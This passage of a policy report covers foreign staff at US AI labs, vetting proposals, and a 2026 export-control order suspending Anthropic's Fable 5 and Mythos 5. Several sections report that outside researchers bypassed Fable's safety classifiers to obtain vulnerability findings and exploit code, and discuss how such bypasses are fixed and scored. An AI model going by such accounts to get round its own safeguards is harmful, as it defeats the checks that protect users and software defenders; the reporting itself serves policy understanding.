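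A ban on foreign staff would also leave open some routes by which know-how reaches China. Using only customer accounts, a competitor can question an American model many thousands of times and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the companies accused of this. But distillation gives the copier an imitation, not the original weights, so labs would still need to guard the weights against insiders.

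### Who leaves, and who no longer comes

Most of the Chinese researchers already in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 people with first degrees from Chinese universities who were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten included some very capable people, such as Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI.

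The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that most of those who had trained in the United States went back to China, however long they had stayed. This doesn't show that most foreign-born researchers leave America, because a sample of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company omits nearly everyone who remained. The more important finding is that over half of the 356 had never worked or studied at an institution outside China, so the United States had no chance to keep them or turn them away.

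The share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned home rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Another researcher of the same name left Anthropic for Google, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

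The larger change is in arrivals. Stanford's index, which found the 89% drop since 2017, also found that more AI researchers still enter the United States than leave it, according to Fortune (2026). One obstacle is the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, which is limited to 85,000 a year, far fewer than employers want, according to Axios' *U.S. needs more scientists from abroad to compete with China, study says* (2023). In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers hired from abroad, initially for a year, where employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars. A frontier lab that offers a researcher millions can afford this, but a university or small start-up often can't.

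Permanent residence takes much longer to get. In 2023 CSET put the wait for a common type of employment-based green card at about four years for Chinese applicants. Indians whose turn came in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years, compared with four for those whose turn came in 2010. Export controls do not count green-card holders as "foreign persons", so these delays increase the number of lab employees whom the controls can reach.

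The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it about researchers' ties to China. The labs draw their future recruits from students like these.

China has made it more attractive for researchers to stay or return. Its Qiming recruitment programme offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. KrASIA found the large Chinese technology companies Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou looking for returnees at NeurIPS. The pay is modest by the standards of American labs. The Chinese-born researchers who spoke to The Economist said their reasons to go back were a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families.

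The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States, and The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits may keep people in China, but they also give talented students a reason not to join a Chinese lab.

### The idea of barring foreign staff

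In 2026 Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, according to a report in The Information that Just Security summarises. The companies objected, and the president's June executive order on AI did not include the idea. But on 12 June the Commerce Department's order on two Anthropic models barred the company's foreign employees from them until the end of the month.

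Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that applying the same rule to every lab might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. That is probably too strong, since a lab could continue with its American staff. But it would lose people mid-project and have to decide which of its remaining employees could do their work. A rule that also covered offices abroad would be especially hard on Google DeepMind, which has thousands of researchers in Britain.

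### How vetting would work

Just Security proposes vetting instead of a ban. Makers of aircraft and advanced chips have employed foreigners under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS expects the plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks.

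A frontier model can produce new controlled information on request, whereas the controlled material in an aircraft factory is mostly a known set of drawings and files. If an employee tests whether an unreleased model will help with a chemical weapon, the answer may be controlled technology, in which case the lab has released it to that employee.

A lab would begin by sorting jobs by how much damage a person could do with the access each job gives. For most employees, it would check only their immigration status and whether they are on government lists of restricted people.

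Staff who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological, chemical or cyber abilities, would have their foreign contacts reviewed. Just Security takes the idea for this review from the American arms rules, under which a company looks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties there.

For the few employees who can move the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards, the lab would borrow from the guidelines for government security clearances, which consider factors including foreign influence and financial vulnerability. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the lab would keep checking them for as long as they had that access. The Ding case suggests that the ongoing checks matter most. Prosecutors say he began dealing with the Chinese companies about three years after Google hired him,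 so even a perfect check at hiring would have missed it.

The lab would also log what employees ask a model and what it answers, whereas an ordinary control plan records who opened which file. The logs would discourage misuse, help the lab find violations and give it evidence if it had to report one to the government. They would also contain the most dangerous answers the model has given, so the lab would have to guard them as carefully as the model.

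If a job still requires controlled material, the employer applies for a licence for that one employee. Officials read the CV in the application for signs that the person might pass the technology on, and they can make approval depend on the safeguards in the control plan. Until they decide, the lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work. A decision could take months, and a model may be out of date within a year, so the proposal is practical only if few jobs need a licence.

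### Chinese nationals

A French or Japanese engineer may not need a licence, because exceptions let companies release certain controlled technology to citizens of partner countries. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign researchers in the counts above.

The arms rules are even stricter than the commercial ones. The State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, and a lab can't always know beforehand which set of rules a model's answer will fall under. Just Security proposes keeping Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as some chemical and biological tests, while letting them use frontier models for everything else.

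Just Security argues that a person's contacts and conduct, rather than nationality, should decide the outcome wherever possible. In practice, they are hard to separate from nationality. If a lab mechanically counted regular travel to China and continuing contact with Chinese citizens against people, a Chinese researcher who flies home every New Year and calls her parents on Sundays would fail the test, as would most of her Chinese colleagues. A French colleague's trips to Lyon would not count against him. A sensible reviewer would distinguish family from business ties, but the senators fear that Beijing would use those same family ties.

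The licensing rules don't closely match the risk that a researcher will leak a model's weights. A Chinese researcher with a green card doesn't need a licence, even if her parents still live in China, and neither does an American citizen with gambling debts. A lab that wanted to protect its weights would therefore vet everyone who could copy them, regardless of nationality.

### California law and Memorandum 11

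Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act protects job applicants and employees during background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or connections must describe the inquiry to them in writing, get their written consent and let them request a copy of the report.

For an ordinary job, this helps protect people from false rumours. But a report on possible links to a foreign intelligence service may show the person under suspicion what investigators know and how they found out. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can keep companies from making such checks at all.

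Just Security suggests two ways round this. Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a small number of sensitive AI jobs. Or the federal government could do the sensitive part of the check itself, keep the evidence and send the lab only a recommendation about access. The second would need no new state or federal statute on background checks, but if a researcher lost access because of a mistaken recommendation, neither she nor the lab could examine the evidence against her.

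The administration has already offered some help of this kind. According to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, a week before the order to Anthropic. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, shared intelligence on threats and better security for data centres.

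This commits the government to very little. No company has to take part, the agencies can form a partnership that includes no vetting, and the text sets no standard for deciding whom to clear. The text also doesn't mention foreign employees, so the hope that it will help them keep their jobs is Just Security's interpretation. Anthropic would have to ask for this help from a group of agencies led by the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk a few months earlier. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a researcher who lost her access after a government check could not use it to regain access.

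## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreigners could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and dropped the requirement on 30 June. The US government had never used export controls to take a commercial AI model off the market. No court ruled on whether the law permits this, so the government could try it again.

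### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of endangering national security and labelled it a "supply chain risk", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, calling the label retaliation.

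Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully against Anthropic. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that it had not. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model. Anthropic had also brought a narrower case before the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September a divided panel of that court decided that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to keep Anthropic's Claude models out of its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider.

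Neither case dealt with export controls, which a different department runs under a different law. But the quarrel explains why many people suspected a grudge was behind the Commerce Department's letter.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that seemed to rule out this sort of intervention. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

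Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The main change was to the early-access period. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

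Taking part is voluntary, and the section on frontier models says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits that provision to David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who feared that a licensing system would serve the biggest labs. But the provision limits only what officials can do under that section. It leaves in place the powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department in export law, so the department could demand a licence ten days later without formally breaching the order. The voluntary system also did not exist yet, since agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design it.

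### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber-defence programme, while Fable was for the general public. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

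Anthropic had tested these safeguards with the US government and UK AISI before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the finding reached the White House. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that one official told Politico export controls were "a last resort". Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of the problem.

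The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. By Monday the company's engineers were at the Commerce Department, and talks continued daily for two weeks.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list named more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not cover Fable, the version with more safeguards, so Fable stayed offline longer than Mythos. This makes some sense if the government was worried about who could use the model, because Mythos went to known organisations and Fable to anybody with an account.

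The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when Glasswing's foreign partners could use Mythos again.

### A licence requirement for one company

Most export controls are public rules. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, publishes a list of the types of item it controls, and every company that sells such an item has to check the list. BIS can also send a private "is-informed" letter telling a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter, without the public comment period that usually comes before a new rule.

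BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they normally apply to particular buyers and often precede a public restriction. Lutnick's letter applied to every buyer outside the United States and many inside it.

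Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to a client note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, a regulation known as section 744.22, lets BIS demand a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

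That regulation is an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. It could easily justify requiring a licence for sales to China, or to a middleman suspected of supplying China, but Lutnick required one for Canada too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department might answer that online access is easy to resell, so a ban on Chinese customers alone would achieve little. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using this regulation against every foreign person.

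The procedure was also unusually quick. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not have to consult them before sending an is-informed letter that imposes a licence requirement.

### Foreign nationals and foreign persons

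Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, described an order to suspend access by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The government's letter, which Bloomberg saw, used the term "foreign person" instead. Its main clause, reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence for supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

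Permanent residents are not "foreign persons", so green-card holders in San Francisco could have kept using Fable without a licence, although Anthropic's description covers them too. Rozenshtein likewise writes that a control on the models' weights would affect Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

The clause also covers some people whom Anthropic's description omits. It applies to any destination abroad as well as to any foreign person, so Anthropic would have needed a licence for an American to use Fable in Lyon. The table compares the two wordings, assuming that using a model remotely counts as exporting it, which is disputed.

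| User | Anthropic's description ("any foreign national") | The clause in Lutnick's letter |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen in Texas | Not covered | No licence needed |
| Indian citizen with a green card, in California | Covered | No licence needed |
| French citizen on a work visa, in California | Covered | Licence needed |
| Canadian citizen in Canada | Covered | Licence needed |
| American citizen in France | Not covered | Licence needed |

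The difference had no practical effect on customers, because Anthropic cut off all of them, but it mattered more to Anthropic's staff. Permanent residents at the company could keep working with the models only if it followed the legal definition rather than its own public description. Anthropic did not say which it followed in either of its two statements on the order. Lutnick's second letter added to the confusion by exempting "foreign national employees", a group that includes permanent residents who had never needed an exemption.

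### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic could not reliably check a user's nationality at the moment of use, and the letter took effect at once. If it had covered only users abroad, the company could have tried to block connections from other countries. But a connection from Chicago may come from an American, a permanent resident or a Danish student, and only the student is a foreign person. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have had to collect and check documents from a very large number of people. It had a few hours on a Friday evening, and Lutnick was threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

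Business customers were even harder to sort, because many of their requests come from software rather than a named user. Greenberg Traurig also warned that some of this software switches automatically to a developer's newest model. A company could therefore have been using Fable within days of its release without anyone there deciding to.

Most customers lost access to Anthropic's best models but could still use its older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8. On 14 June about 80 cybersecurity specialists, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, published a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems.

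### The bypass and Anthropic's reply

The government said it issued the order because somebody had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Sacks said this made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws it revealed were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too.

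Anthropic later reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including a small model of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not have got elsewhere.

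Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had a great deal of money at stake, but the government has published no opposing evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done an analysis itself, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

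The government has a better argument than the one about these particular flaws. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so only the safeguards keep the public from using what Anthropic calls the best system available for finding and exploiting software flaws. Outsiders had got past those safeguards, if only slightly, within three days. Officials might reasonably have feared that somebody less friendly than Amazon would soon get further. Anthropic admits that no developer can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so it tries to make each one narrow or hard to find. It says nobody has found a "universal" bypass of Fable, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

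Anthropic responded with a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests from programmers. It fixed the bypass that Amazon had found but didn't resolve the fear that someone would find another. This suggests that officials either eventually accepted Anthropic's general approach or had other reasons for the delay.

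Officials also gave other reasons. One told Axios on the day of the order that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. This would have been a reason to delay Fable even if its safeguards had held. According to Semafor, the government also worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry fits the regulation Lutnick cited better than the bypass does, but it was about Mythos and doesn't explain why the public lost access to Fable.

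Some people suspected that the government simply wanted to punish Anthropic. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Judge Lin's later finding of retaliation makes the suspicion more plausible, though that finding concerned the Pentagon's label, not Lutnick's letter. The Commerce Department also settled with Anthropic in under three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to ruin the company.

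### Does export law reach remote use?

The legal dispute is about whether Anthropic exports anything when a user in Canada sends Fable a question and gets an answer back.

BIS had long held that such use is not an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside export controls as long as the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions widely, and they were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letter, and its passage in the House suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

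BIS's own definition of a "release" also weakens the government's position. When the bureau wrote the definition in 2016, it explained that a theoretical chance of access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. A chat with Fable arguably doesn't reveal how the technology works either.

The government has two possible answers. The first relies on distillation. The department could argue that a user who asks enough questions ends up with something close to the model, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs copy its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review casts doubt on this argument. The rules exclude compiled programs from deemed exports even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from them, so it is hard to see why laborious extraction should count for a model.

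The second answer is to treat the model's replies as the export. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a working cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, and it avoids the problem of what counts as a release, since the user receives the reply. But it would support a ban only on dangerous replies, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including for harmless uses such as recipes and tax returns. To defend that, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous replies from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

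The letter's legal basis was weakest for Anthropic's millions of customers and strongest for the few employees who can access the model weights. Letting a foreign employee copy or inspect the weights is probably a release of technology in the ordinary sense.

Another law, the emergency-powers act behind American sanctions, might not have helped. It lets the president restrict many foreign transactions, and the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of the act against "informational materials", such as books and films, and a company could argue that a model's answers count as such materials.

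### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion filed its case in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order.

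Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control act, and also raised the point about informational materials. It called the harm to its business "existential", saying that a company that loses the best model for a few weeks cannot recover the ground it loses to competitors. This seems exaggerated for an 18-day interruption during which Opus 4.8 still worked, though nobody knew in June how long the interruption would last. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave the broader reason that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

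Legion dropped the case in early July, days after the department withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court never ruled on the question of remote use. An affected company could raise the question again after a new order, but if the government settles each case within a few weeks, it may avoid a ruling for years.

### Allied users and Anthropic's own staff

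UK AISI was evaluating the models when it lost access to them, The Next Web reports. The order was about weak safeguards, yet it cut off an institute that had helped to test those safeguards and could have kept looking for gaps. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British companies had been testing the suspended model and hospitals had been piloting it. Fable had been out for three days, so any hospital trial of it must have been brief.

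Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it cut off foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence (Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). The second letter did not restore those governments' access, since the list it approved was American. They later tried to regain access to Mythos through both Washington and Anthropic.

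Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both models on 12 June and regained Mythos on 26 June. Rozenshtein had warned that a ban might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The ban may have slowed the repair but did not stop it, since Anthropic trained and tested its new classifier within those weeks. The company has not published how many people lost access or which projects were delayed.

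### OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6

The order changed how OpenAI behaved, or at least how the government dealt with it. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this and called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards a wider release in the following weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also complained that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

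No licence requirement for OpenAI has been reported, so formally it volunteered. But it had just seen its main rival lose its best product for two weeks. Developers are free to refuse early access, but Kessler, who runs export controls, told the July hearing that labs which ignore the process in the June executive order now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

For its part, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside staff and compute for joint research. It had offered some of this for nearly two years, so not all of it was a concession to get Fable back. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way of scoring bypasses by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily others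 could find them. Anthropic says the bypass behind the June order would score very low on added ability. If officials agreed to use such a scale, a company would have some idea in advance of what might lose it a licence, though the scale would still be voluntary and written partly by the companies it measures.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the security institute RUSI, warns that without a common standard each lab has to negotiate with Washington alone. A company that the government has just labelled a security risk is in a poor position to negotiate.

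### Did the order help Chinese suppliers?

Critics of the order often argue that it will drive foreign buyers to China. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so the US government cannot switch off a customer's own copy. The cybersecurity specialists who wrote to Lutnick say the best of these models are only months behind the American ones. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* mentions reports that they can do most of what Fable does.

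RUSI gives examples of demand for Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Singapore has based its national AI programme on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. These examples show that Chinese models were already popular, but not that anybody switched to them because of the June order. The models are also free or cheap, which would attract buyers whatever Washington did. RUSI notes that the American labs don't publish their worldwide customer lists, and neither RUSI nor the German Marshall Fund gives sales or usage figures from before and after 12 June.

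A large switch to Chinese models in those 18 days is also unlikely. A customer who lost Fable could move to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening by changing a setting, whereas running a large Chinese model privately requires chips and engineers. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 matched Fable on the disputed flaws, but that finding covers only a few fairly easy tasks, and open models were still well behind the best closed ones in October's general rankings. A switch is more plausible over several years. A foreign ministry or bank choosing a system to keep for a decade now has to allow for another letter like Lutnick's, and it may accept a weaker model that it can keep running.

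## How allied governments sought access to Anthropic's Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026, and within a week a British government institute had published tests of it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not get access until September, and the version it received was no longer the newest. Between April and September, the European Commission met Anthropic repeatedly, accepted a rival model from OpenAI and waited for legal powers to demand access. The June order barring foreign nationals interrupted the talks.

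### Why governments without Mythos were worried

Large programs contain unnoticed mistakes, some of which let an intruder read files or take over a machine. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it to the program's maintainers or write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) says frontier AI will cut the time needed to find a flaw from days to hours. Mythos could also write exploits. Farrell's *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network without human help.

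When an American company uses Mythos to repair its own product, a ministry in Lisbon that uses the product gets the repair in the next update. But nobody in America will check the tax software that only Portugal uses, or the payment system a German bank wrote for itself. In April, Germany's central bank warned that European governments needed to request Mythos to protect their financial institutions. Several American banks were already arranging access, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*.

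Access was also more useful the earlier it came. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Defenders who had Mythos could repair their software before attackers got similar tools, so each month of negotiation shortened the head start the Europeans could gain.

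Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that companies were already repairing their software with models less sophisticated than Mythos. He expected a few painful years but no "doomsday". At the same hearing, Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said the debate should cover all models like Mythos, and that Europe also had to get basic precautions right (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction".

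### Who got Mythos, and which version

Anthropic has released several versions of Mythos, and much of the confusion about who had access comes from mixing them up.

| Date (2026) | Who gained or lost access | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 initial partners, including large American companies | Mythos Preview |
| April | UK AISI, for testing | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements | Mythos Preview |
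| 9 June | A few Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | All users lost access | Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | More than 100 American companies and agencies regained it | Mythos 5 |
| September | ENISA, for testing | Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1 |

Britain's early access let UK AISI publish its tests six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, the government wrote to business leaders about the increased risk. British departments also held hackathons with frontier models and found over 400 vulnerabilities in government systems (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*).

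On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing well beyond its first members, which were mainly American. It added power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and suppliers whose code many governments use. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

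A single unnamed source gave the Financial Times a list of countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight countries in western Europe. The list is incomplete, because it covers only 14 of the 15 or more countries. Each country is listed because some organisation there was chosen, which doesn't mean that its government could use Mythos.

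Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, but the two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of that access, according to a Bloomberg report that Business Standard published as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Some accounts from June seem to have treated the offer as if ENISA already had the model. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, states that ENISA and NATO received Mythos 5 on 2 June. This can't be quite right, because Anthropic's announcement concerned Mythos Preview and the company released Mythos 5 a week later. The German Marshall Fund describes an agreement in early June to give ENISA access, which fits the later dispute better.

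### OpenAI's offer and the talks with Anthropic

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that by 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without starting to discuss access (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*). Anthropic had also turned down an invitation to a hearing at the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. A Dutch member called this "extremely worrying".

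That day OpenAI offered the EU GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model for vetted security workers. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission, saying the company was also contacting member states. He said he wanted Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure to be properly defended.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on UK AISI's tests. It passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, and Mythos passed 68.6%, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to finish one of the institute's long simulated attacks. The gap in scores is too small to show that GPT-5.5 was better, but lacking Mythos in May put the Europeans at less of a disadvantage than one would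 have thought from the argument over access. That disadvantage grew somewhat in June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to make a generous offer. Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish companies BBVA and Telefónica were among the European businesses already using GPT-5.5. A company that helps a government defend its networks is also well placed to sell it other products. The Commission was also deciding whether to classify ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", which would put it under stricter EU rules. Raconteur suggests the offer was partly meant to improve relations with Brussels.

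The Commission wanted to protect European institutions without giving up any of its rules in exchange. In July, Regnier said of planned technology talks with the United States that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Anthropic wanted to control who used Mythos and for what. It said it did not have good enough safeguards for a general release of such a model and knew of no other developer that did, so each partner had to satisfy it on security before getting access.

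Within three weeks of OpenAI's offer, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access. Bloomberg attributes the proposal to EU lobbying. Competition may also have helped, since the Europeans could now turn to Anthropic's main rival if Anthropic made them wait. In May, about 30 members of the European Parliament had also asked for ENISA to be able to test such models.

The June order then made OpenAI look like the more dependable supplier. On 22 June, with Mythos and Fable switched off, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) listed OpenAI partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. By 8 July the company had added the Netherlands, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). It had set up all of these partnerships within about a month.

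But a second American supplier protects an ally only against the first company's decisions. The US government can restrict both companies, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in late June.

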